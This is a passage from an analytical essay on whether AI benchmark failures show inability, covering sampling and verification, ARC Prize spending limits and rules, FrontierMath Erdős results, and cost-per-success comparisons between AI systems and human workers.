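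The models in both of these 2024 papers are long out of date, but newer work has found the same gap between producing a right answer and picking it. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised coverage on a set of hard problems from 60.3% to 68.9%, while the share answered correctly after selection went from 37.9% to 38.0%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes the chance of success as the chance that some attempt is right, multiplied by the chance that the checker then ranks a right one highest. To improve the second, *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proposes ignoring rare answers and letting a scoring model choose among the common ones. According to the paper's theory, this keeps large samples from making results worse, but it can't select a right answer that the model gives only once in a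 thousand attempts. Repeated calls to an imperfect checker also tend to repeat the same mistake, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives conditions under which extra calls lower accuracy.

Developers can also train a model so that each attempt is more likely to succeed, often by rewarding answers that a checker accepts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that such training can raise the success rate of single attempts while lowering the share of problems the model solves at least once in 256 attempts. A model that used to solve some problem once in 200 attempts might then do better on average but never solve that problem. The claim that the model cannot solve it at any cost would be true only of the new version.

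### Straight lines on logarithmic charts

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, looked for brute force in the way costs rise. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he began with the chart that OpenAI used to introduce o1. Its accuracy on a mathematics contest rose in a nearly straight line as it used more computation. But the computation axis was logarithmic, meaning that each equal step along it multiplied the computation by the same factor. If *S* is the score and *C* the cost, a straight line on such a chart means

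*S* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*, and so *C* = 10^((*S* − *a*)/*b*)

Each additional *b* points therefore costs ten times as much as the previous *b* points. Ord later reported in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that 100 times as much inference compute commonly takes a reasoning model from about 20% to about 80% on a test, which makes *b* 30 points. If the model scores 20% at $1 per problem, it will score 50% at $10 and 80% at $100.

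Ord called exponentially rising cost "the characteristic signature of brute force" because cost often rises this way when someone keeps repeating the most basic approach. He didn't claim that it proved o1 or o3 worked that way. Refined methods can have exponential costs too, and he guessed that o1 did better than brute force, since it would hardly have taken so long to develop otherwise. He complained that the chart couldn't show this. The curves in *Large Language Monkeys*, where the models just made repeated attempts, looked equally straight between about 20% and 80%.

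I think the straight line says as much about the tests as about the models.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of problems that a model solves once in 10 attempts, once in 100 and once in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve roughly one more group, so the score rises by about the same amount each time the cost grows tenfold. This makes a roughly straight line when cost is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Bay and Yearick derive a similarly slow rise from the spread of difficulty among problems. A cleverer method, tried on problems with the same spread, could also produce a straight line.

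Ord therefore proposed looking at other features of the curve, such as its plateau and its slope. If earlier systems levelled off at 40% whatever anyone spent and a new one levelled off at 80%, that would be substantial progress. He illustrated a change in slope with alpha-beta pruning, a technique that lets game-playing programs skip moves that can't affect their choice. A program that looks six moves ahead, with 30 options at each move, has to examine 30⁶ positions, or 729 million. Pruning can at best halve the exponent, which leaves 30³, or 27,000. Ord was less impressed by a system that reaches the same scores for a fixed fraction of the cost, which only moves the curve to the left. To tell these cases apart, developers would have to test old and new systems at overlapping costs, preferably alongside plain repetition and people.

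On these criteria, the evidence for o3-preview was weak. Nobody had published results for o1 and o3-preview at the same cost, and only o3-preview had trained on ARC puzzles. Ord's later comparisons are more informative. The released o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, and on two tests GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3. Both are shifts to the left. Ord also compared an Anthropic model with a reasoning model probably derived from it. The reasoning training helped only a little when the outputs were of equal length, but it let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and most of the improvement came from the extra tokens. That looks more like a higher plateau, because the training made extra spending worthwhile when it previously wasn't.

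Ord's ranking makes sense for judging whether a method is fundamentally better, but it suits the commercial reading of "cannot" less well. Cutting costs by a constant factor of a thousand wouldn't change the slope, but it would bring the cost of a $3,000 puzzle down to $3, which is what Ord thought an untrained person would charge.

### How blind was the search?

If "brute force" means trying possibilities blindly, o3-preview can't have succeeded that way. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill a ten-by-ten grid, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 10⁻⁹⁷ chance of including the right one. For a thousand attempts to help, the model must already have narrowed the possibilities enough to have a chance of very roughly one in a thousand or better of producing the right grid on each attempt.

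A search can also be limited to sensible rules without using the puzzle to decide which to try. A programmer writes a list of basic operations, such as rotating a grid or changing a colour, and the computer tries every short sequence of them until one reproduces all the examples. With 100 operations, there are a million sequences of three and 100 million of four. ARC Prize said that "basic brute enumeration" had reached up to 50% on ARC-AGI years earlier, far above GPT-4o's 5%. Something close to real brute force could therefore solve about half of the test, although it relied on a person to choose the operations and on examples the computer could use to check every candidate. A score of 40% would have been poor evidence that a model could reason about new puzzles, but o3-preview's 75.7% with six attempts is much better evidence.

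Chollet claims that extra compute could not have got GPT-4 to o3-preview's scores, but ARC Prize's report includes no heavily sampled run of GPT-4 to support this. The closest experiment supports it only in part. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and used the puzzle's examples to choose among them. His score rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of programs and reached about 50% on public puzzles. Extra compute and a good check therefore helped an older model far more than Chollet's remark suggests, but GPT-4o still fell well short of the 82.8% that o3-preview scored on the public puzzles with six attempts.

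### Does a lucky hit show an ability?

The philosopher Anthony Kenny pointed out in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975) that a hopeless darts player may hit the bull's-eye once in his life without having the ability to hit it. Other philosophers have since tried to explain what he lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes Alfred Mele's distinction between simple and intentional ability. Anyone who rolls a six was able to roll one in the simple sense, but an intentional ability requires some control over the result. The entry also presents Romy Jaster's proposal that someone has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to.

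By Jaster's standard, a model that solves a puzzle once in a thousand attempts lacks the ability to solve it. But the answer depends on what counts as an attempt. If the model makes 1,024 tries and a perfect checker picks out any correct one, the combined system solves the puzzle in 64% of runs. Under the rule that McFadyen and colleagues used, at least two successes in five, the combined system would pass about 94% of the time, and the model alone would pass about once in 100,000 tests. Similarly, if the darts player throws a thousand darts and a friend removes all but the best, the pair can reliably deliver a bull's-eye, and it would be odd to call that luck.

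Given Kenny's point, people can therefore still claim that a model cannot do something reliably in one attempt. They can also deny that high coverage is an ability when only someone with the answer key could find the right attempt. But the point is no defense of the claim that no AI system can do the task if a system regularly picks the correct answer from its own attempts and submits it, as o3-preview did when it scored 87.5%.

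A rare success need not be a fluke. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the right answer to a school-level word problem, and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. Even on problems that the model got right at most a tenth of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, and three of the other four came from a problem whose official answer was wrong. Unlike the darts player, who hit his single bull's-eye with no better technique than his misses, the model had worked the problem out in the sound solutions.

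### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and yet only one be intelligent, because they process information differently. He imagined a machine that, much like Aaronson's, takes its replies from a stored table of sensible conversations. It would pass the Turing test, but Block thought it had no intelligence.

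Block's argument lets someone accept o3's results and still say that "o3 does not really reason", but it doesn't let them deny that a system can do a task it has done, since his machine does hold a perfectly good conversation. The argument also gives no reason to think that o3-preview resembles the machine. The semi-private puzzles were unpublished, so OpenAI could not simply have stored their answers, although the model may have learned kinds of rules from similar puzzles. Working differently from a person isn't enough to show that the model lacks intelligence. Block said that if we met Martians who behaved like us but had quite different psychological mechanisms, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they were intelligent.

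This argument does not depend on cost. Block's machine would be just as unintelligent if it cost nothing to run, and a high cost would not make a system's reasoning any worse. Anyone who concludes from its cost that o3-preview was not intelligent needs a view of intelligence in which efficiency matters.

### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced ARC, Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how far the tasks go beyond that experience. He objected to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because developers can achieve almost any level of skill at a particular game by building in knowledge of it or training on enormous amounts of play, and the resulting program may be useless at anything else. By his definition,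 if two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed less knowledge and practice is more intelligent.

Efficiency in Chollet's formula concerns information, not money, so a price of thousands of dollars per puzzle does not in itself count against a run. He mentioned computation, time and energy as things that a fuller definition could include, but left them out. Under the 2019 definition as written, o3-preview's training on 300 ARC puzzles therefore matters more than its 1,024 attempts at each new one. ARC Prize later gave cost a larger role in its o3 report, which made efficiency, such as the cost of computation, a required part of reporting results. It said that the industry still had to work out how best to measure efficiency.

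When computation is included, the definition supports the claim that o3-preview was much less intelligent than a person who solves the same puzzles for $5. But it can't support the claim that the model was unable to solve them, because a system must have acquired a skill for us to measure how efficiently it did so. The definition also doesn't help defend ARC Prize's June 2024 claim, which didn't mention efficiency.

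## What do prizes with a spending limit test?

Six months before it tested o3-preview, ARC Prize made efficiency a condition of winning. Its launch post said, without mentioning cost, that ARC-AGI was impossible for modern AI, but its competition rewarded only programs that could solve the puzzles on one modest machine in half a day. The rules of such a prize also bar entries for reasons unrelated to cost, so when nobody wins, the spending limit may not be the reason. This makes the prize a weaker test than it appears of the claim that AI cannot do a task within an ordinary budget.

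### The rules from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, ARC Prize offered $600,000 to the first team to solve 85% of its 100 private puzzles. Entrants uploaded their programs to Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and Kaggle ran each one for up to 12 hours on a machine with a single graphics chip. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) valued that computation at $10, or $0.10 per puzzle. The programs had no internet access, so entrants could use downloadable models such as Llama 3 but not models that run only on their developers' computers, such as GPT-4o. To collect a prize, entrants had to publish their code.

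A day after the launch, ARC Prize (2024) explained these rules. It limited computation to reward efficiency, because otherwise an entrant could succeed with brute-force search. It banned internet access to reduce cheating and contamination, and it required open code to counter the secrecy of large AI companies. If someone beat the test privately, ARC Prize would keep the prize open until somebody reproduced the result in public. It therefore accepted from the start that an AI system might pass the test without winning the prize.

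The computation limit did constrain entries at that point. The best entry of 2023 had used all five hours allowed by the earlier rules, on a weaker chip, so ARC Prize doubled the computation for 2024. It had less reason for the 85% threshold, which it called "somewhat arbitrary". At launch it had presented 85% as the average human score on the public evaluation puzzles, but it withdrew this claim because researchers had tested people only on the easier training puzzles. It had also considered thresholds as high as 95% to 100%.

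For 2025, ARC Prize (2025) switched to the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, raised the reward for scoring 85% to $700,000 and doubled the allowed computation again. It valued a run on the new machine at about $50, five times the previous figure, although the computation had only doubled. Teams now had to publish their code before learning their official score.

ARC Prize has given two figures for the 2025 spending limit. Its leaderboard describes a budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or $0.42 each, but its competition page made the Grand Prize conditional on an efficiency of about $2.50 per task, or $300 for 120 tasks. The hardware set the actual limit, because entrants had to use a machine supplied by Kaggle, and a full run on it was worth only $50. Even $0.42 is probably too high. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a 2026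 entry that worked through 240 tasks on Kaggle, the semi-private and private sets together. If runs in 2025 also covered both sets, the limit was $0.21 per task, which is close to the $0.20 that ARC Prize reported for that year's winner. ARC Prize did not explain the $2.50 figure, which had no effect because no entry came close to the 85% score needed for the Grand Prize.

In 2026, reaching 85% on ARC-AGI-2 no longer wins the Grand Prize. The rules that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) set out in March gave the largest award to the top score, whatever it was, and a $200,000 bonus to the first solution to reach 85%. By June, ARC Prize had cut the bonus to $150,000 and assigned a $275,000 Grand Prize to the best written account of a solution, judged on six criteria. Someone will probably win this Grand Prize even if every entry scores far below 85%, so the bonus is the award that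 shows whether any entry reached that score. A separate contest for ARC-AGI-3, the third generation of the test, offers $700,000, but only to an agent that scores 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* (2026). Both contests ban internet access and unpublished code. ARC Prize (2026) scheduled the results for 4 December 2026.

### The $10,000 leaderboard

Many people, including the organisers, were curious about the models that the competition excluded, so in 2024 ARC Prize opened a second leaderboard that allowed internet access and let each entry cost up to $10,000. The leaderboard offered no prizes, but ARC Prize would refund up to $2,500 of what an entrant spent reproducing a new high score. It hoped the gap between the refund and the spending limit would encourage entrants to economise.

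Chollet and colleagues described this as about 1,000 times the computation of a Kaggle entry. That is right for a whole run, but the second leaderboard's $10,000 had to cover 500 puzzles, while Kaggle's $10 had to cover only 100. The second leaderboard therefore allowed $20 per puzzle, 200 times Kaggle's $0.10.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still applies the same limit and, according to its note, shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. ARC Prize gave this as its reason for removing o3-preview's 87.5% in March 2025. A fixed total is an odd limit because it allows more per task when the test is shorter. Over the 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, $10,000 allows $83 per task. A system that spent $60 per task would qualify at $7,200, but it would have cost $30,000 on the 500 puzzles of 2024.

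The limit also doesn't apply to everything ARC Prize publishes. In September 2026 it announced a run of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the cost as $26,000. A chart with a cost limit can show the best score within that limit, but someone who wants to know whether any system has done the task has to look for results the chart leaves out.

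### What the organisers thought money could buy

ARC Prize never really believed that the puzzles were beyond AI at any cost. When it introduced the second leaderboard, it said that an exhaustive search through combinations of simple operations would solve ARC-AGI given unlimited computation, and that such a search would not be very expensive for someone with a data centre. This seems to conflict with the word "impossible" in its launch post, unless "modern AI" excluded it.

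Chollet and colleagues later estimated that a less crude approach like Greenblatt's, which used GPT-4o to write candidate programs, would reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of several million dollars for 100 puzzles. They concluded that scores could no longer be given without a compute budget, since any method based on search would do better with more computation. o3-preview's 87.5% cost about $456,000 for 100 puzzles at the December 2025 price. That is a fortune for grid puzzles, but several times less than the organisers had expected such a score to cost with a known method.

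### What the entrants achieved

Nobody reached 85% in 2024. The MindsAI team came closest, with 55.5%, but could not win a prize because it chose not to publish its code. Another team, the ARChitects, won first place with 53.5%. Both teams retrained their models on the examples in each test puzzle.

The best entry on the second leaderboard, by Jeremy Berman, scored 53.6% on the semi-private puzzles, although entries there could cost 1,000 times as much as those on the first and use commercial models. Chollet and colleagues thought this suggested that massive computation might not be necessary to beat ARC-AGI. It might equally have meant that nobody had yet found a good way to spend the money. Less than six weeks after the competition closed, o3-preview scored 75.7% and, at the prices of the time, stayed within the same spending limit.

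The Grand Prize went unclaimed again in 2025. The winning team, NVARC, solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and the runner-up solved 16.5%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) also reported results for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that the competition rules excluded. The company Poetiq had written a harness for it, which is software that made the model repeatedly check and refine its answers. The table compares these systems with AlexNot, the program that Case and Danger entered in 2026.

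| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task | Cost per success | Allowed in the competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.3% (public tasks) | $0.000035 | $0.0003 | yes |
| NVARC | 24.0% (private tasks) | $0.20 | $0.83 | yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 | no |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 | $57 | no |

Poetiq's harness raised the score by 23 points, and each additional solved task cost about $131, more than twice the average of $57.

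The costs in the table are of slightly different kinds. NVARC's is the value of the machine it ran on, while Gemini's is what Google charges customers, which may include a profit. AlexNot's estimate works out to less than half a cent per hour of processor time, which seems very low. Even if the true price were ten times higher, AlexNot would still be more than 500 times cheaper per task than NVARC.

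AlexNot searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples, keeps and varies the better ones, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to decide what to try. It contains no neural network. Case and Danger consider its score of 13.33% comparable to the top three scores of 2025, the lowest of which was 12.64%. But they tested AlexNot on public tasks, while ARC Prize tested the others on private ones, so the comparison is only rough.

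The spending limit can't explain why AlexNot missed 87% of the tasks. It finished all 240 Kaggle tasks in under five minutes, and the limit of $0.21 per task would have allowed it to cost 6,000 times as much. Case and Danger used the spare time to run NVARC's program alongside it, and the combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. During the competition, that leaderboard shows scores on semi-private tasks, so the difference from NVARC's 24% on the private set doesn't exactly measure AlexNot's contribution.

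A small model has also come close to the old target on the first generation of the test. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (Cognizant, September 2026) reports that a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, solved about 76% of the public puzzles. Training it and generating the answers took a little over four hours on one modern chip. A group of eight such models reached about 80%. Cognizant reported these figures itself, they come from the easier public set, and the chip is much faster than the one Kaggle supplied in 2024. Still, o3-preview's score of 82.8% on the same puzzles cost an estimated $8,880. If Cognizant's result holds up, entrants in 2024 were held back more by the lack of a good method than by a lack of money.

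### Cheap runs after expensive preparation

The spending limit applies only to the run on Kaggle. Entrants can spend as much as they like beforehand on training a model and making practice puzzles. According to Chollet and colleagues, successful entries in 2024 relied heavily on such additional data, and one collection available to entrants held 400,000 ARC-style puzzles. NVARC's 2025 entry also relied heavily on artificial puzzles, but its $0.20 per task excludes the cost of making them.

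This fits awkwardly with the reason ARC Prize gave for the limit. It quoted Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, which takes account of practice but not computation, whereas the competition's rules limit computation but not practice. People objected, with some reason, that o3-preview had trained on 300 ARC puzzles, but an entrant could have trained on hundreds of thousands without breaking the rules.

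A low cost per task can therefore mean that a system works out new rules efficiently, or that its developers did much of the work in advance. Keeping puzzles private prevents a system from memorising the answers, but the system may still have trained on very similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues believe such training now affects commercial models too. When they tested a version of Gemini 3, it correctly assumed which number stood for which colour in ARC puzzles, although their instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They thought this familiarity helped the model, but couldn't measure how much.

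### Why an unclaimed prize is weak evidence

By July 2026, commercial models had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the score for which ARC Prize had offered $700,000 a year earlier, but nobody had won the money. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, at what he called a negligible cost per task. It would have been wrong to infer from the unclaimed prize that AI could not solve these puzzles, and perhaps also wrong to infer that solving them was expensive.

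The rules excluded such models regardless of price. Gemini 3 Pro cost $0.81 per task, which was above the $0.21 or $0.42 that the Kaggle hardware allowed but well below the $2.50 on the competition page. It would have been ineligible at any price because it runs on Google's computers and Google doesn't publish it. To find out what the spending limit alone prevents, someone would have to run the same system on the same tasks with different budgets. A Kaggle competition can't provide this comparison, since every entry gets the same machine. The second leaderboard doesn't either, because it lifted the ban on closed models at the same time as it raised the budget.

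The open-source rule has a similar effect. MindsAI had the best program in 2024 and stayed within the hardware limit, but it did not release its code, so the prize would have gone unclaimed even if it had scored 86%. A forum post called *Francois Chollet inadvertently limits his claim on ARC-AGI* argues that the rules therefore measure how good open-source AI is, and cannot show whether any AI system is very general. A reply to the post defends the internet ban as the only real way to keep the secret puzzles from leaking. Both points seem right. The ban protects the test from contamination, but it also means the prize cannot settle what closed models can do.

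The reward may also be too small to attract the companies best placed to win it. A company that sells access to its model would have to give the model away to win $700,000. ARC Prize acknowledged the complaint that even its whole prize fund was tiny compared with the value of the breakthrough it hoped for. It replied that the money was meant to raise awareness and interest researchers in new ideas.

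An unclaimed prize shows only that, by the deadline, no team that chose to enter had an open program that reached 85% on that machine. Chollet and colleagues went further in January 2026. They judged that AI could reach 85% accuracy on these puzzles mostly through engineering, but that reaching it efficiently would take fundamental science and new ideas. If GPT-5.6 Sol's cost was as low as Alberto suggests, ordinary progress on commercial models closed much of that efficiency gap within about six months, though without an open solution and perhaps with the help of training on similar puzzles.

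A claimed prize would be far better evidence. A program that solved 85% of the private puzzles for $0.21 each would refute both the claim that AI cannot do so within an ordinary budget and the claim that it cannot do so at any cost. Anyone could use the published code to check the result.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI, which maintains the FrontierMath problems, has come closer to testing the effect of a budget alone. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose conjectures that, if solved by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, limited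 to $300 and 72 hours.

Closed models could take part, and a correct proof counted no matter who owned the model. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247, and all its other attempts reached the spending limit. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

In one of those attempts, Astra disproved problem 1, a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count the proof because it cost $405, which was over the $300 limit. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices at the time, so the researchers had counted its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to be about twice as expensive, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost up to $572. If OpenAI had charged the same for Astra as for Sol, the proof would have raised the official score from 2 to 3. As with ARC Prize's three estimates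 for o3-preview, whether a success fell within the limit depended on the price list.

The mistake also gave Astra wrong information while it worked. An agent in this test can look up how much of its budget remains, and when Astra had actually spent $300, the tool showed about $140 left. Astra might have divided its effort differently if the tool had shown the true figure, so its score may differ from what a model with a correctly stated $300 budget would have achieved.

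The researchers then made further attempts with Astra, many with more money and some with a different agent set-up. Counting all attempts, including those in the official run, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

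The spending limit clearly mattered here. Astra solved problems 1, 548 and 571 only in attempts that cost more than $300. A limit of $700 per attempt would have been enough for all five problems, though Astra would have needed some luck with the last two. The time limit mattered less, since every success that cost less than $300 took 19 hours or less.

The cost of the successful attempts alone greatly understates what the successes cost. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total for all attempts at over $220,000, or $44,000 for each of the five solved problems, and the official run at roughly $20,000, which is what 68 attempts would cost at $300 each. Most of those attempts actually cost about $550, so the official run probably cost nearer $37,000. The additional attempts therefore cost over $180,000 and solved only two more problems, 548 and 571, at more than $90,000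 each. The successful attempt at problem 548 cost $363, which leaves out nearly all of this spending.

For the $300 limit, Adamczewski and Bloom give an expected cost of about $10,000 per solved problem, which they think may be modest for an important open question. A single success refuted the claim that AI could not prove the conjecture in problem 548 at any cost. Luck doesn't weaken that refutation, though it might with a multiple-choice question, because a proof that passes the check is a proof however the model found it. But one success in three attempts doesn't show how reliably Astra could do it again.

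Astra's failures are less informative. The researchers completed 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems, about three for each, and none succeeded. But a model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, so there may be a few of these problems that Astra could have solved with more attempts.

The budget also had to cover translating the proof into Lean. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. A model in this test could therefore find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it. The 3% score measures success at both finding a proof and formalising it for $300.

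By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, twelve more than Astra had solved in the attempts reported on 1 September. Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI published in October. The failures at $300 were therefore poor evidence that AI could not solve the problems, though they were good evidence of what the tested models could do in one attempt at that price.

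## When does an AI system cost no more than a person?

ARC Prize and Epoch AI chose their spending limits largely by judgement, so anyone who dislikes a result can say the limit was too high or too low. The cost of paying a person is a less arbitrary limit. An AI system reaches human-cost parity on a task when its cost per success is no higher than a person's. The commercial reading of "AI cannot do X" is then hard to defend, because anyone willing to pay a person could get the same result from the system for no more money. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra played the games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people typically needed, but each game it solved cost roughly six to ten times as much as paying people.

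An AI system's cost can be compared with a person's only on tasks that a person can do. Nobody had proved the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, so there was no price for a human proof to compare with the cost of Astra's.

### Counting the failures

The simplest estimate of cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. But someone usually has to check the answers, and a wrong answer that gets past the check can do damage. Including both gives

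cost per success = (*c* + *v* + *m* × *h*) ÷ *r*

where *c* is the cost of an attempt, *v* the cost of checking it, *m* the chance that the attempt is wrong and the check misses it, *h* the harm from each missed mistake, and *r* the chance that the attempt is right.

In an invented example, an accounting firm pays a bookkeeper $20 to reconcile a client's monthly accounts, and an AI agent can attempt the same job for $2 with an 80% chance of success. At $2 ÷ 0.8, or $2.50, per success, the agent seems to cost an eighth as much as the bookkeeper. If an employee spends $4 worth of time checking each attempt, the cost per success rises to $6 ÷ 0.8, or $7.50. If the check misses a quarter of the failed attempts, 5% of all attempts reach the client with mistakes. If each of those costs the firm $300 to fix, the cost per success is ($2 + $4 + $15) ÷ 0.8, or $26.25, which is more than the bookkeeper's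 fee.

The bookkeeper makes mistakes too. If 2% of her accounts contain one that costs $300, her cost per success is ($20 + $6) ÷ 0.98, or $26.53, and the agent is very slightly cheaper. If a missed mistake costs $600 instead, the agent comes to $45 and the bookkeeper to about $33. The price of tokens hardly affects these last comparisons, which depend mainly on how often each of them makes a mistake that nobody catches and how much that mistake costs.

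An agent with a low success rate can still save money. Suppose the check catches every failure and the firm passes failed jobs to the bookkeeper, who charges *H* per job. Each job then costs *c* + *v* + (1 − *r*)*H* on average. This is less than *H* exactly when (*c* + *v*) ÷ *r* is less than *H*, which is the condition for human-cost parity. An agent that succeeds one time in ten can be worth trying if an attempt and its check together cost less than a tenth of the bookkeeper's fee.

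### Cost-of-pass

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) used the simple version of the formula to compare language models with human experts. They define a model's cost-of-pass on a problem as *C* ÷ *R*, where *C* is the expected cost of one attempt and *R* is the probability that the attempt is correct. They estimate both by running the model on the problem several times. If the model never succeeds, *R* is zero and the cost-of-pass is infinite.

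The cost-of-pass framework treats a human expert as one more way of getting an answer. It assumes that a qualified expert is almost always right, so the expert's cost-of-pass is the fee. The figures for pay and working time come from the people who created each test where possible, and otherwise from related studies, contest time limits or the rates private tutors charge. The frontier cost-of-pass is the lowest figure among all the available models and the expert.

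The cheapest source varied greatly with the task. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, a correct answer cost $15.33 on average when the buyer could choose between an expert and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and $2.03 when the choice was between an expert and OpenAI's o3-mini. The small model cost less than $1 per million tokens, so nearly all of the $15.33 must have been expert fees for problems it couldn't solve. For adding two-digit numbers, the small model was cheaper, at about $0.00005 per answer, while OpenAI's o1 cost about $0.02, some 400 times as much. These averages assume that the buyer sends each problem to the cheapest source for it, which in practice the buyer would have to know beforehand.

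Erol and colleagues also found that techniques such as voting among several attempts rarely justified their cost. Voting can't lower the cost per success, because a vote among *k* attempts costs *k* times as much as one attempt but is at most *k* times as likely to succeed, since at least one of the attempts must be right.

But dividing *C* by *R* gives the cost of a correct answer only if checking answers is free. When checking is expensive, a vote among several attempts can save money by reducing the number of answers to check. Suppose an attempt costs $0.10 and is right 40% of the time, while a check costs $10. Checking single attempts until one passes costs $10.10 ÷ 0.4, or about $25 per success. If a vote among ten attempts is right 80% of the time, the cost falls to $11 ÷ 0.8, or about $14.

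### What people cost on the first two ARC tests

Chollet put the cost of having a person solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle at $5, and Ord put it at $3. By Chollet's figure, o3-preview cost about seven times as much as a person per solved puzzle with 6 samples, and about a thousand times as much with 1,024. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize has put the human cost at $17 per task.

These human prices are high for the work involved. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the third generation of the test, reports that people take on average about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task. Paying $5 per ARC-AGI-1 task therefore works out to $600 an hour, and $17 per ARC-AGI-2 task to $204 an hour. At a wage of $20 an hour, the same tasks would cost 17 cents and $1.67. Nobody can hire a stranger for 30 seconds, so someone with a single puzzle might well have to pay $5,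 but someone with ten thousand should get a much lower rate.

Whether an AI system costs no more than a person can depend on the rate used for the person. Gemini 3 Pro cost $2.61 per solved task on ARC-AGI-2, which is far less than a human cost of $17 but more than one of $1.67.

If a person costs $17 per task, the model could save money even though it solved only 31% of the tasks. Trying it first for $0.81 and paying a person for the remaining 69% would cost about $12.50 per task. With Poetiq's harness, the model has a 54% chance of success but costs $31 per task, so trying it first would cost about $39, more than twice the price of using a person for everything. Both figures hold only if someone can spot the wrong answers without solving the puzzles again.

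### How ARC-AGI-3 compares a system with people

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games instead of puzzles with example answers. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to learn by trying things. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones require the player to combine what they learned earlier.

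The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. If a typical person who completes a level needs *h* actions and the system needs *a*, the system scores

(*h* ÷ *a*)²

for that level, up to a maximum of 115%. A system that needs 20 actions where a person needs 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. ARC Prize squared the ratio so that a system which takes far too many actions can't collect much credit. To save money, it also stops a system that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, by which point finishing would earn only 4%.

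Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 6. A system's score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed, so a system that completes only the first five of six levels can score at most 15/21, or 71%. The final score is the average over all games.

ARC Prize made the human standard easier to match after the preview of the test. It originally used the second-best player as the baseline for each level, but a lucky early choice could decide the result. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a change to the median player. Together with a higher maximum per level, this raised scores by about half a point.

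The median includes only people who completed the level. A forum user called momom2 objected to this, complaining that ARC Prize sets human performance at 100% without working out what an average person would score. The objection has some merit. In the data ARC Prize has published for its 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), so an average tester would presumably score well below 100%. But leaving out the people who failed makes beating the baseline more impressive, because the system is compared only with people who succeeded.

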